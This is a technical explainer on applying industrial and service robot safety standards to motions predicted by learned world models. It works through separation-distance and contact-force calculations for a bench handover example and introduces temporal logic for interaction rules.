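# Enforcing safety standards and human-interaction rules on the motions a robot's world model predicts

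## Robots, world models and the rules they must keep near people

Most robots at work today are industrial machines that repeat one task, such as spray-painting cars or assembling circuit boards. Around 5 million of them are in use, according to *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026). Their paths hardly change, so an engineer can check them before the machines go into service. Engineers can't do this for the robots that developers are now building for warehouses, hospitals and homes, because learned software generates their motions in response to whatever the cameras show, and nobody can list those motions in advance. These robots include arms on a bench, wheeled platforms and humanoids. Makers shipped about 2,500 humanoids in 2024 and may ship around 82,000 in 2026. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements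 a day gets 100 movements wrong a day.

Safety rules limit how close a robot may come to people, how fast it may move near them, and how hard it may press if it touches someone. Conventional safeguards apply these limits to current sensor measurements. Some newer robots also have a learned model that predicts what will happen if the robot moves in a certain way, so engineers could apply the limits to a predicted motion before the robot makes it. Whether this protects anyone depends on the quality of the prediction and on every other step between the written rule and the motors.

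### Policies, world models and rollouts

A policy is the learned function that chooses the robot's actions from its observations. The observations are typically camera images and joint angles, often with an instruction in plain language, and the actions are commands such as joint velocities. A world model is a learned model that takes an action as input and predicts what the robot will observe afterward, or an internal summary of it. The video model in *DreamX-Phi 1.0* (2026), for example, predicts future camera frames from an action sequence it is given, and generates no actions. Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026) point out in *From World Models to World Action Models* that such a model cannot run a robot without a planner or some other decision mechanism.

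Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, write the interface of a world model in two parts. In slightly shortened form they are:

$$z_t = e(h_t), \qquad p(z_{t+1},\, o_{t+1},\, c_t \mid z_t,\, a_t)$$

Here h is the history, meaning every observation up to time t and every action before it. The encoder e compresses this history into the latent state z, a vector that summarises the scene. The second part is a probability distribution over the next latent state, the next observation o and a safety cost c, given the current latent state and a candidate action a. It is a distribution because the same action can have more than one outcome. The safety cost is a number that should be high when something harmful happens. The full version also includes a task reward and a variable for events such as the end of an episode. Many models output only some of these quantities.

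To predict further ahead, the software feeds the predicted latent state back into the model with the next action, and repeats this for as many steps as needed. The resulting sequence of predicted states is called a rollout. Errors can accumulate because each step starts from the output of the previous one.

The latent state z is a learned summary rather than the physical state of the room, and what it retains depends on training. Wang and colleagues note that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in something that matters for choosing a safe action. A model trained on picking up parts could in principle produce nearly the same z whether or not a hand is behind the part, and no rule applied to z afterwards could recover the difference.

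### Kinds of world model

World models differ mainly in what they predict, and this decides how easily anyone can check a rule against the prediction.

Latent models predict the next latent state directly. *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (Jain, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for the Franka Emika Panda, a common research arm. The encoder takes two camera views and the joint readings. The model then predicts a block of future latent states from the most recent states, a sparse memory of older ones and the planned actions. A pretrained decoder can turn the predictions back into images and joint positions, which some other latent models cannot do. Speed is the main advantage. With the same number of refinement steps on one graphics processor, WEAVER generated a ten-second sequence in 4.78 seconds, while the earlier model Ctrl-World took 14.65 seconds, longer than the sequence itself.

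Video-generating models predict a robot's future camera images. The Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, fine-tuned the video generator Veo 2 on robot data. Given the current image and a series of future robot poses, the resulting model generates matching footage for four cameras. Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Video World Models*, explain that the approach appeals to roboticists because physics simulators need costly hand-built scenes and handle soft objects badly. They also report that video models still generate objects that appear, vanish or deform in impossible ways. A person can inspect the footage, but realistic footage is weak evidence that the predicted physics is correct. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Robotic Manipulation*, warn that a visually plausible prediction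 may get contact wrong, and rules about force depend on contact.

Occupancy and object-based models predict geometry, such as which parts of space will be filled or where the points on each surface will move. The idea is well established in driving research. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes occupancy models as giving up pixel-level realism for a structure closer to what planners use, such as free space. For robot arms, *PointWorld* (Huang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) represents the scene as a cloud of 3D points from a depth camera, and the robot's planned motion as a second set of points computed from its known shape. The model predicts how far each scene point will move over ten steps of 0.1 seconds. Distances in metres are much easier to compute from this output than from a latent vector. The model is limited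 for work near people because its input is a static capture of the scene, which does not directly record how fast someone in view is walking.

Joint world-action models predict the future and generate the robot's actions together. *Cosmos 3* (NVIDIA, 2026) trains a single network on language, images, video, sound and actions. The network works as a simulator or as a policy, depending on which of these are inputs and which are outputs. This is convenient for developers, but it weakens one possible safeguard, checking a proposed motion by predicting its result, because two outputs from the same network can share a mistake.

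These categories overlap. Jain and colleagues' latent model can output video, and a system with a latent core may also output occupancy.

### Planning, training and testing

In planning, the robot compares the predicted results of candidate motions just before it moves. Huang and colleagues' planner adds random variations to a nominal path for the gripper, then predicts and scores the result of each one. It averages the variations, giving far more weight to those with better scores, and repeats the procedure. The planner in *DexLatentWorld* (2026) similarly samples many action sequences and narrows the search around the best. It executes only the first part of the best sequence before planning again from a fresh observation, which limits how long a bad prediction can affect the motion. Jain and colleagues' method is simpler. The policy proposes four short action sequences, and the robot executes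 the one with the highest predicted score. This raised the success rate by 14% on average over five tasks.

The scores in these planners measure progress on the task. Huang and colleagues add terms for path length and for staying within the arm's reach, but neither they nor Jain and colleagues include a term for distance to a person. Enforcing a safety rule therefore requires an extra term or a separate check.

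A world model can also supply experience for training. In *Physical Canvas* (2026), a policy tries alternative behaviours in rollouts that predict both vision and touch, a fixed reward model scores the outcomes, and only the policy changes. Jain and colleagues generated several rollouts from the same starting point, kept the best one if it beat the expected result by a set margin, and trained the policy on it. The success rate on the real arm rose by 38%. They describe this as improvement without real-world interaction, which is true of the last step, but they first fine-tuned the world model on 50 real attempts per task. After such training, the policy may run without the world model. The policy keeps any errors it learned from the rollouts, and without the world model there are no predictions at run time to apply rules to.

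The remaining use is testing, in which the policy acts inside the world model and receives generated images in place of camera images, so the real arm never moves. The Gemini Robotics Team compared such tests with more than 1,600 real trials of eight policy versions on a two-armed robot. The tests ranked the versions well, but the predicted success rates were lower than the real ones.

In one safety test, the team edited hazards into images of the scene, then ran a policy in the video model to look for dangerous behaviour. When told to grab a red block quickly, the policy moved the gripper to the block and into contact with a human hand. The team then rebuilt the scene with real props, and the robot behaved in the same unsafe way. A generated video can therefore reveal a contact before anyone gets hurt, but this test did not measure how often such videos miss contacts or how much force is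 involved. The episodes lasted eight seconds, people judged the outcomes by eye, and the team lists contact with small objects among the model's weak points.

### A worker walks up to the bench

The example used throughout is a robot arm on a workbench that holds a finished part and moves it towards the place where a worker will take it. The tool at the end of the arm moves at 1.0 m/s, and the worker approaches at 1.6 m/s. The system needs 0.1 seconds to react once a danger becomes detectable, and the arm then needs 0.4 seconds to stop. These values are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic.

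The worker moves 0.8 m in the 0.5 seconds the arm takes to react and stop. If the arm is heading straight for the worker, the tool moves 0.1 m during the reaction time and another 0.2 m while braking at a constant rate. Together, the worker and the tool close the gap by 1.1 m. If the arm starts to react when the gap is smaller than this, it could still be moving when it meets the worker. The safety standards base the required distance on such quantities and add margins.

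A sensor that measures the gap could trigger the stop at 1.1 m without any world model, but a rollout can give the robot more time to react. Suppose the gap is now 2.0 m. If neither the arm nor the worker slows down, the gap shrinks by 2.6 m every second and reaches 1.1 m after about 0.35 seconds. A planner whose rollout predicts this can slow the arm early or choose a path that leads away from the worker, so the work continues without an emergency stop.

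The time between predicted states also matters. Jain and colleagues' model predicts five states per second, and the gap in the example closes by 0.52 m from one state to the next, almost half of the distance at stake. A check made only at the predicted states could therefore miss the moment when the arm comes too close. With Huang and colleagues' step of 0.1 seconds, the gap closes by 0.26 m between states.

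The example also needs more than one rule, because a worker cannot take a part from a gripper 1.1 m away. Either the arm stops before the worker takes the part, or it keeps moving slowly under a different rule that permits contact but limits the contact force.

### From the written rule to the moving arm

People often use "rule" for three things. The first is a requirement, which a standard sets out in words and numbers for manufacturers and the engineers who install robots. The second is a constraint, which is a condition in software on measured or predicted quantities that a motion must satisfy. The third is the behaviour, which is what the arm does next to the worker. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. It treats a passed safety check as showing only that an action satisfied one encoding of the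 requirement, on the evidence available at the time.

Five links connect the rule to the behaviour.

| Link | In the handover | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | The arm must not be able to reach the worker while it moves. | The rule leaves out a hazard, such as a heavy part that slips from the gripper. |
| Test | Software compares the gap with a required distance at each predicted step. | The software measures the gap from the tool and ignores the part that sticks out beyond it. |
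| Predicted quantity | The rollout gives the future positions of arm and worker, and the gap follows from them. | The rollout places the worker farther away than the worker will be. |
| Decision | A planner or a filter accepts the motion, changes it or stops the arm. | The planner selects a motion that passes only because its prediction is wrong. |
| Executed motion | Controllers and brakes carry out the decision. | The arm brakes later, or follows its path less closely, than the prediction assumed. |

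The first two links can fail even when the prediction is correct. Tsai and colleagues describe a robot that moves a desk lamp whose cord has caught on a glass pitcher. The arm keeps its distance from the pitcher and so passes the test, but it still pulls the pitcher off the table. This is a thought experiment, but they also cite 30 trials of CORE, a system that infers safety boundaries from camera images for a four-legged robot. CORE's remaining failures came from misreading the situation or putting a boundary in the wrong place, not from failing to enforce a correct boundary.

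*DreamTrue* (2026) reports that in simulated two-armed tasks, earlier world models predicted successful completions after grasps that had failed. In the handover, the same error would produce a rollout in which the worker has the part and steps back, while the real worker is still reaching for it.

Planning can make a modest prediction error worse, because a planner searches through many candidate actions and may choose the one where the model is most wrong. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026) reports a related problem: optimising a single learned score could favour action sequences whose predicted end state, once decoded, did not match the goal. Using the same world model, Pham and Bera added a second check on the decoded state, a better starting guess and a different search method, which together raised mean success across four control domains from 77.5%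 to 94.8%. The experiments tested reaching goals with no people involved, and the gain can't be attributed to any one change, but it shows that how a planner uses predictions matters a good deal.

In their safety survey, Wang and colleagues single out prediction errors that change a safety-relevant decision, such as whether a plan counts as feasible or which plan ranks as safest. Suppose a test requires a gap of at least 1.1 m. If the rollout predicts a gap of 1.50 m and the true gap will be 1.40 m, the motion passes either way, so the error is not dangerous. If the rollout predicts 1.15 m and the true gap will be 1.05 m, the same 10 cm error lets through a motion that the test should have stopped. Average accuracy over a large set of videos does not distinguish between these two errors.

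Standards committees write the safety rules, control engineers have long experience with testing trajectories and with braking, and machine learning supplies the predictions. So far no safety standard has been found that prescribes checks on a world model's predictions, though one may exist or be in preparation. For now, anyone who wants to enforce a rule on a predicted motion has to combine these three bodies of work without such a guide. Wang and colleagues, whose survey draws on 163 works, name the scarcity of studies that follow a prediction all the way to its consequence as one of the survey's main limitations.

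## What the safety standards require in numbers

The safety standard a robot must meet depends on where it works and whether it can stay upright without power. An arm bolted to a factory bench falls under a mature standard, but a humanoid in the same factory doesn't yet have its own.

### Which standard covers which robot

The International Organization for Standardization's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), usually called ISO 10218, is the main standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot alone, which counts as partly completed machinery. Part 2 covers the finished installation, including the tool, the workpieces, the program and the equipment around the robot. Both parts replaced editions from 2011. The revision took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). The new editions also absorbed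 most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for workplaces that people and robots share. Much of the research literature still cites ISO/TS 15066.

ISO 10218 assumes a workplace closed to the public, where the people near the robot are working adults. Part 2 excludes medical robots, household products and service robots that the public can approach, among other uses. It covers an arm mounted on a mobile platform, but not the hazards of the platform's driving.

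ISO 13482 covers robots that serve people outside industry, and its published edition dates from 2014. The draft of its successor, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers personal and commercial use. The Serbian standards body ISS lists the final draft as registered on 24 July 2025, and ISO still listed it as awaiting approval in June 2026.

None of these documents fully covers humanoids. In its proposal for a new standard, ISO explained that ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of moving about, ISO 13482 leaves out factories, and ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, excludes machines that must actively balance. The new standard, ISO 25785-1 (*Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*), is now a committee draft. It covers any industrial mobile robot that keeps itself upright through active control, on legs or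 wheels. These robots need separate treatment because they can fall when they lose power. Carole Franklin, who directs standards work at the US trade body A3, told a conference that the project began in May 2025 and that publication is planned for around May 2028, ZDNet Korea reported in February 2026. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it. ISO also has a working draft for industrial mobile robots that do not need to balance.

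| Robot | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Arm at a factory bench | ISO 10218-1 and -2 | Published in 2025 |
| Arm on a mobile platform in a factory | ISO 10218 for the arm, other standards for the driving | Separate standard for industrial mobile robots in working draft |
| Service robot in a home or shop | ISO 13482 | 2014 edition, with its replacement in final draft as of June 2026 |
| Humanoid in a factory | ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft, publication planned for about May 2028 |

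### Why the standard judges the application

ISO 10218 no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", though manufacturers sell robots under that name. The introduction to BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the British edition of Part 2 with identical text, states that only an application can be developed, verified and validated as collaborative. The robot is one component of the application, and the danger often comes from another component. The standard contrasts a small load that can hurt someone, such as a hot bolt, with a large harmless one, such as a box of tissues.

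In the handover, an arm speed that is acceptable when the gripper holds a rubber seal may be unacceptable when it holds a bracket with a raw metal edge. The bench matters too, because a hand caught between the gripper and the bench top cannot move away. A learned policy can change the application without changing the robot by picking up an object or choosing a path that nobody considered during validation.

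Part 2 has requirements for three ways of working close to a moving robot. In hand-guided control, a person leads the arm directly. Speed and separation monitoring must stop the robot before anyone can touch it. Power and force limiting permits contact but limits how hard it can be. Software could check a predicted motion against the numbers in the requirements for the last two methods.

Not all of the numbers are mandatory. The separation formula is in Annex L, which is normative, so anyone who claims conformity has to follow it. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) explains that clause 5.14.6 also makes limiting contact a normative requirement, but that the tables of limits for 29 body regions moved into Annex M, which is informative. Because an informative annex gives guidance, an engineer may justify other limits, though few would want to defend higher ones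 after an accident.

### Speed and separation monitoring

The protective separation distance is the smallest gap that the method allows between a person and any dangerous moving part of the robot. The formula adds up how far everything could move before the robot has stopped, then adds allowances for what the sensors miss:

$$S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

The first three terms are distances travelled. Pupa, Arrfou and colleagues (2021), in *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration*, write them as integrals of speed over time:

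$$S_h=\int_{t_0}^{t_0+T_r+T_s} v_h\,dt \qquad S_r=\int_{t_0}^{t_0+T_r} v_r\,dt \qquad S_s=\int_{t_0+T_r}^{t_0+T_r+T_s} v_s\,dt$$

T_r is the time the robot system needs to react, and T_s is the time it then needs to stop. The person's speed towards the robot is v_h, the robot's speed towards the person is v_r, and v_s is the robot's decreasing speed while it brakes. The person keeps walking during both periods, so S_h covers T_r + T_s. C is how far a part of the body can enter the sensing field before the sensor detects it. Z_d is the uncertainty in the person's measured position, and Z_r is the uncertainty in the robot's position.

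With constant speeds and even braking, the integrals reduce to simple products. The table gives their values for the speeds and times of the handover and adds assumed margins for intrusion and position errors.

| Term | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Worker walks, S_h | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) | 0.80 m |
| Robot reacts, S_r | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| Robot brakes, S_s | ½ × 1.0 × 0.4 | 0.20 m |
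| Intrusion, C | assumed | 0.10 m |
| Position errors, Z_d + Z_r | assumed | 0.06 m |
| Protective separation distance, S | | 1.26 m |

The margins increase the earlier 1.1 m to 1.26 m. Almost two thirds of the total comes from the worker's walking, which the robot can reduce only by shortening the time during which the worker walks.

In *Safe physical HRI*, Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019) applied the formula to a real robot and got a similar figure, 1.17 m. Their KUKA LBR iiwa arm moved at up to 1 m/s and took 0.43 s to stop. The total included 0.85 m for the person, 0.10 m for the reaction and 0.22 m for braking. They set the intrusion distance to zero because nobody could enter the workspace unseen. Their camera software tracked points such as the nose and wrists, so they then added the size of the body and of the robot around each point. This raised the distance from the end of the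 arm to 1.28 m for the nose and 1.33 m for a wrist. When they measured from the robot's fixed base instead, they had to add the arm's full reach of 0.8 m.

Some inputs are open to choice. Svarny and colleagues used the arm's average speed while it braked and acknowledged that this departs slightly from the specification's very conservative demands. Assuming full speed until standstill would have given a distance of about 1.38 m, and in the handover it would give 1.46 m.

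The person's speed is another such input. The usual 1.6 m/s is for walking. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains that ISO 13855, which sets how far from a hazard to place safeguards such as light curtains, also has a value of 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand or arm. Allowing for a worker who reaches for the part at that speed adds 0.20 m to the required distance. The same standard gives the intrusion distance of a light curtain as C = 8(d − 14), where d is the size of the smallest object the curtain can detect and both lengths are in millimetres. A curtain with d = 26.5 mm would give the 0.10 m assumed here.

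Slowing down reduces the required distance considerably. Pupa and colleagues solve the formula for the robot's speed, which gives the maximum speed towards the person for each measured gap. If the handover software always assumes the worst stopping time of 0.4 s, the arm may move at 0.5 m/s once the gap is at least 1.11 m. A slower arm also stops sooner. If it always brakes at 2.5 m/s², it stops from 0.5 m/s in 0.2 s, which reduces the required gap to 0.74 m. When the arm moves sideways or away from the person, S_r and S_s are zero, and with the 0.4 s stopping time the worker's movement and the margins still require 0.96 m.

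Many working installations are cruder than this. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells in which a laser scanner monitors a protective field and a wider warning field. The robot runs at its nominal speed while the warning field is empty, slows in proportion as a person comes closer, and stops once the person enters the protective field. Pupa and colleagues note that such systems typically don't measure the person's speed.

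The formula already makes a prediction, because it assumes that the worker in the handover will keep approaching at full speed for the next half second. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, argue that the usual assumption of constant human speed causes unnecessary stops, and they add the person's measured acceleration. If the worker slows to a halt at the bench over that half second, they cover 0.40 m instead of 0.80 m, and a gap of 0.86 m is enough. A world model that predicts this could let the arm keep working at that gap, but if the worker does not slow down, the gap is 0.40 m too short. The position allowances don't cover this error, because Z_d describes how accurately a sensor locates the person now, not how accurately a model predicts where they will be.

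A humanoid's stopping time is uncertain because it depends on how the robot balances and where it is in its stride. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* therefore uses the longest stopping time measured and presents the result as a bounded value, not a certified distance. The calculation also has to include the robot's walking speed, since its whole body may be moving toward the person.

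### Power and force limiting

Power and force limiting lets the worker take the part while the arm is still moving, but restricts the force and pressure on each body region. The limits come from studies of when pressure starts to hurt, so they are meant to keep contact well short of injury. ISO/TS 15066 provides a way to convert force limits into speed limits, which software can check before contact more easily than force.

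The conversion treats the body part as a mass on a spring. Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, set out the steps. A spring of stiffness k that is compressed until it pushes back with force F stores the energy F²/2k. The collision supplies that energy. In a fully inelastic collision, the robot and the body part move on together afterwards, and conservation of momentum fixes their common speed. The kinetic energy lost in the process is ½μv², where v is the relative speed before contact and μ is the reduced mass of the pair:

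$$\frac{1}{\mu}=\frac{1}{m_H}+\frac{1}{m_R}$$

Here m_H is the effective mass of the body part and m_R that of the robot. If all the lost energy goes into the spring, then

$$\frac{F^2}{2k}=\frac{1}{2}\mu v^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad v=\frac{F}{\sqrt{\mu k}}$$

When F is the maximum permitted force, v is the highest permitted relative speed. In the specification, the robot's effective mass is half the mass of its moving parts plus the full mass of its load. An arm with 20 kg of moving parts, carrying a gripper and part with a combined mass of 2 kg, has an effective mass of 12 kg. This value is used for the handover.

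The specification distinguishes two kinds of contact. In transient contact, the arm bumps into a body part that can recoil. In quasi-static contact, the arm clamps the body part against something, such as the bench, and keeps pressing. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a critical review of these constraints, notes that the transient limits are twice the quasi-static ones except for the skull, forehead and face, where there is no increase.

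*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the body model of the 2016 specification. The last column below gives the formula's result for a 12 kg robot and a body part that can recoil, with the force limit doubled.

| Body region | Clamping limit | Stiffness | Effective mass | Speed limit for a transient contact |
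|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.35 m/s |
| Lower arms and wrists | 160 N | 40 N/mm | 2 kg | 1.22 m/s |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 10 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.72 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.58 m/s |
| Lower legs | 130 N | 60 N/mm | 75 kg | 0.33 m/s |

For the hand, the reduced mass is 0.6 × 12 / 12.6 = 0.57 kg, and 280 N divided by the square root of 0.57 × 75,000 gives 1.35 m/s. For the chest, the reduced mass is 9.2 kg, and the same force limit gives 0.58 m/s. A free hand tolerates a faster arm because it is light and gets pushed aside, absorbing little energy. An engineer should check these inputs against Annex M before using them, since some values may have changed when they moved into the 2025 edition.

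The limit applies to the relative speed. If the worker's hand moves towards the arm at 0.5 m/s, the arm can move towards the hand at up to about 0.85 m/s. Checking a predicted motion therefore requires the speeds of both the hand and the arm, and the part of the body the arm would hit.

The pressure limit may be stricter than the force limit. According to a German-language technical guide to the 2025 edition from the machinery-safety firm IBF Solutions, pressure limits matter most for edges on tools and workpieces, while force limits are usually decisive for broad or padded surfaces. Svarny and colleagues assumed a contact area of 1 cm² on the chest. The pressure limit then allowed 240 N, compared with 280 N under the force limit, and the permitted speed for their robot, whose effective mass was also about 12 kg, was 0.50 m/s. They read the specification as forbidding any contact between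 a moving robot and the head, although its table contains force values for the skull and face.

### Disputes over the permitted speed

The calculation for the hand assumes that the hand can move away. If the bench holds it in place, its effective mass in the formula is infinite, and the reduced mass equals the robot's full 12 kg. The permitted speed then falls from 1.35 to 0.30 m/s with the transient limit of 280 N, and to 0.15 m/s with the clamping limit of 140 N. Holding the chest in place has much less effect because the chest is already heavy. Its permitted speed falls from 0.58 to 0.51 m/s with the transient limit, and to 0.26 m/s with the clamping limit.

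The specification did not settle which calculation applies. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, found that the specification defines the two kinds of contact twice, in conflicting ways. An early page separates them only by whether the body part can recoil. A later page also requires quasi-static contact to last for an extended time and transient contact to be short. If the arm hits a hand lying against the bench, detects the collision and pulls back at once, as most collaborative robots do, the hand can't recoil but the contact is brief. That contact is quasi-static under the early definition and neither kind under the later one. A guide from TÜV Austria, an inspection company, describes transient contact as lasting at most half a second, which would encourage an assessor to apply the higher limit.

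Kirschner and colleagues calculated the permitted speed of four commercial arms (a KUKA iiwa, a Techman TM5, a Universal Robots UR10e and a Franka Emika arm) under different interpretations of the standard. They then drove each arm into an instrument that imitates a trapped hand, at two positions in the arm's workspace. The force limit was 280 N in every test.

| Reading used for a brief blow to a trapped hand | Permitted speed | Measured peak force |
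|---|---|---|
| Hand can recoil, with a mass of 0.6 kg | 1.25 to 1.29 m/s | Not tested, because the team expected more than the instrument's maximum of 500 N |
| Hand cannot move, robot mass from the specification's rule | 0.28 to 0.40 m/s | 228 to 427 N |
| Hand cannot move, robot mass from a dynamic model (Franka only) | 0.55 m/s | 347 and 413 N |

The recoil reading is clearly unsafe for a trapped hand. Even the stricter reading with the specification's own robot mass failed in five of eight measurements. At the same speed, the Techman arm produced 427 N at one position and 292 N at the other, and the formula has no term to account for the difference. The speeds in the study are also about 8% lower than the formula gives for the listed inputs, so the formula's exact speeds would probably have produced somewhat higher forces.

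The study also concludes that the formula is too cautious for the back, where most measured forces stayed below the predicted 420 N. That evidence is weaker because the speeds listed for the back are more than a third below what the formula gives for the stated masses, stiffness and limit, and lower speeds should produce lower forces.

Benzi and colleagues make nearly the opposite complaint, that the formula is severely conservative. Real collisions are rarely fully inelastic, they argue, so the body absorbs less energy than the formula assumes. They also object to the rule of half the moving mass. The mass that a person feels depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the blow. For a contact in direction u, it is

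$$m_R=\left(u^{T} J\, M^{-1} J^{T} u\right)^{-1}$$

where M is the arm's inertia matrix and J, the Jacobian, relates joint speeds to the speed of the contact point. For the Franka arm in Kirschner and colleagues' experiment, this gives 2.9 kg instead of 5.54 kg, and the permitted speed against a trapped hand rises from 0.40 to 0.55 m/s.

The force measurements are a reason for caution about that gain. The Franka arm exceeded the limit by 9 N at worst at 0.40 m/s, and by 133 N at 0.55 m/s with the more realistic mass. The crude mass rule seems to have compensated for something the formula leaves out. Kirschner and colleagues suggest this might be how quickly the arm senses a collision, how much force it needs to sense one, and how far it travels before it stops. The objection from Benzi and colleagues may therefore hold for a body part that is free to recoil but still be bad advice for a trapped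 hand. For a free hand, the robot's mass hardly matters, since halving it from 12 to 6 kg raises the permitted speed only from 1.35 to 1.38 m/s.

*Physical Human-Robot Interaction* favors the stricter of two speed calculations where clamping is possible. The first, which it attributes to ISO, limits the energy lost in the collision. The second limits all the kinetic energy present before the collision, and allows only lower speeds. For a hand and a 12 kg robot under the clamping limit, the first allows 0.68 m/s and the second 0.15 m/s. The review concludes that the ISO approach may underestimate the risk.

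The 2025 edition may have reduced the ambiguity. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* and IBF Solutions, it now distinguishes transient contact from clamping by whether the body part can move away, so a blow to a trapped hand would count as clamping. But Kirschner and colleagues point out that the usual instruments compare the first short peak with the transient limit, whether or not the body part could have recoiled. They also found that a 2020 draft of the new Part 2 still did not define the difference adequately.

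Measurement avoids the formula but takes time. Kirschner and colleagues needed about 0.87 hours to find and confirm a safe speed for one position and one body part. They estimate 5.2 hours for three contact points and two body parts, and someone has to repeat the work whenever the installation changes. Nobody can do that for every new motion of a learned policy. They propose measuring each robot once at many speeds and positions and storing the forces in a map, and suggest building that knowledge into the robot's controller. A check on predicted motions could look up forces in such a map if the prediction gives the place and speed of the contact.

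### Both methods in one handover

Svarny and colleagues combined the two methods in a task much like the handover, in which an operator repeatedly reached into the workspace to replace an object. In one version, the arm ran at full speed until some part of the person came within 1.33 m, then slowed to 0.42 m/s, and stopped at 0.60 m. In another, it stopped at 0.60 m only if the head came that close, and otherwise kept moving slowly. The second version finished the task fastest among those that used a safety method. The camera and software had no safety rating, so the system was a demonstration that a factory could not install.

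Whether the reduced speed of 0.42 m/s is low enough also depends on how the limits are read. The team treated a blow to the chest as the worst case and calculated a limit of 0.50 m/s, which is above the reduced speed. For a hand that cannot move, the same robot would be limited to about 0.30 m/s, even under the transient limit.

At the bench in the running example, suppose the arm slows to 0.25 m/s instead of stopping. It needs 0.1 s to react and 0.3 s to slow down. The worker walks 0.64 m in that time and the tool moves 0.29 m, so with the margins of 0.16 m the arm must begin to slow at a gap of 1.09 m. A speed of 0.25 m/s is within the chest limit even for clamping. It is too fast for a hand caught between the part and the bench, so the engineer has to either arrange the bench so that no hand can get caught there or set the speed to 0.15 m/s. At 0.15 m/s, the last 60 cm of the handover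 takes 4 seconds instead of 2.4.

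## Writing interaction rules as tests on a trajectory

A robot arm that stays within every distance, speed and force limit can still hand over a part badly. It may let go before the worker has a firm hold, keep its grip while the worker pulls, or start moving without warning. Interaction protocols are the rules for such behaviour, and most of them concern the order and timing of events. Software therefore has to check them against the whole predicted motion, not just single moments.

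### Protocols that go beyond avoiding injury

Silano, Afifi and colleagues (2023), in *A Signal Temporal Logic Planner for Ergonomic Human–Robot Collaboration*, divide a handover into approach, reach and transfer. Their robot is a drone with an arm that brings tools to people working on power lines. It may approach the worker from the front, left, right, above or below, but never from behind. The planner, which the team tested only in simulation, brings the drone to the worker, and a separate controller handles the transfer. The transfer is the phase where it matters who holds the object. At the bench, the arm carries the whole weight of the part at first, then both sides hold it, and finally the worker does. The part falls if the gripper opens too early, and the worker has to pull if it opens too late.

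A mobile robot that meets someone in a corridor needs a rule about who goes first, and "always yield" is a poor one. In *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction*, Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues (2020) give the example of a car joining a motorway, where the safest course is to wait until no other vehicle is near, but that isn't reasonable on a busy road. Personal distance is harder to put into numbers. People have to perceive the robot as safe, which may take a considerable margin on top of the protective separation distance, and Kress-Gazit and colleagues argue that there is no model of a "typical" human that would give an engineer a single figure. A rule that the robot must announce its motions requires a light or sound signal early enough for people nearby to react.

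The right way to obey a stop signal depends on the load. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment in which a Franka arm carried water along a test trajectory. With a controller that ignored the liquid, the arm stopped in 0.73 s, but the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. With a controller that allowed for the liquid's motion, the arm took 0.87 s to stop and the water tilted by only 5.3 degrees. One trajectory can't establish a general stopping time, but it does show that a robot required to stop as fast as possible could scald someone if it is carrying hot soup.

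A robot that avoids collisions doesn't automatically follow the other protocols either. In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) tested this on Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, in a laboratory with people, desks and hazard signs. They ran three tasks in which the commanded route was acceptable and three in which it led somewhere the robot should not have gone, five times each. A filter that only avoided obstacles allowed all 15 acceptable runs and prevented none of the 15 unsafe ones.

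### Two temporal logics

Temporal logics are formal languages for rules about sequences of events. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) introduces two of them. Linear temporal logic uses statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the gripper is open". A formula combines these statements using "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "implies" (→) and operators for time.

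| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Next, X φ | φ holds at the next step. |
| Until, φ U ψ | ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that. |
| Eventually, F φ | φ holds now or at some later step. |
| Always, G φ | φ holds now and at every later step. |

"Eventually" and "always" are abbreviations. F φ means "true until φ", and G φ means that "not φ" never happens.

Signal temporal logic replaces the true-or-false statements with conditions on measured quantities and can attach a time window to each operator. For example, F[0, 0.4](v ≤ 0.01) requires the speed v to be 0.01 m/s or less at some time in the next 0.4 seconds.

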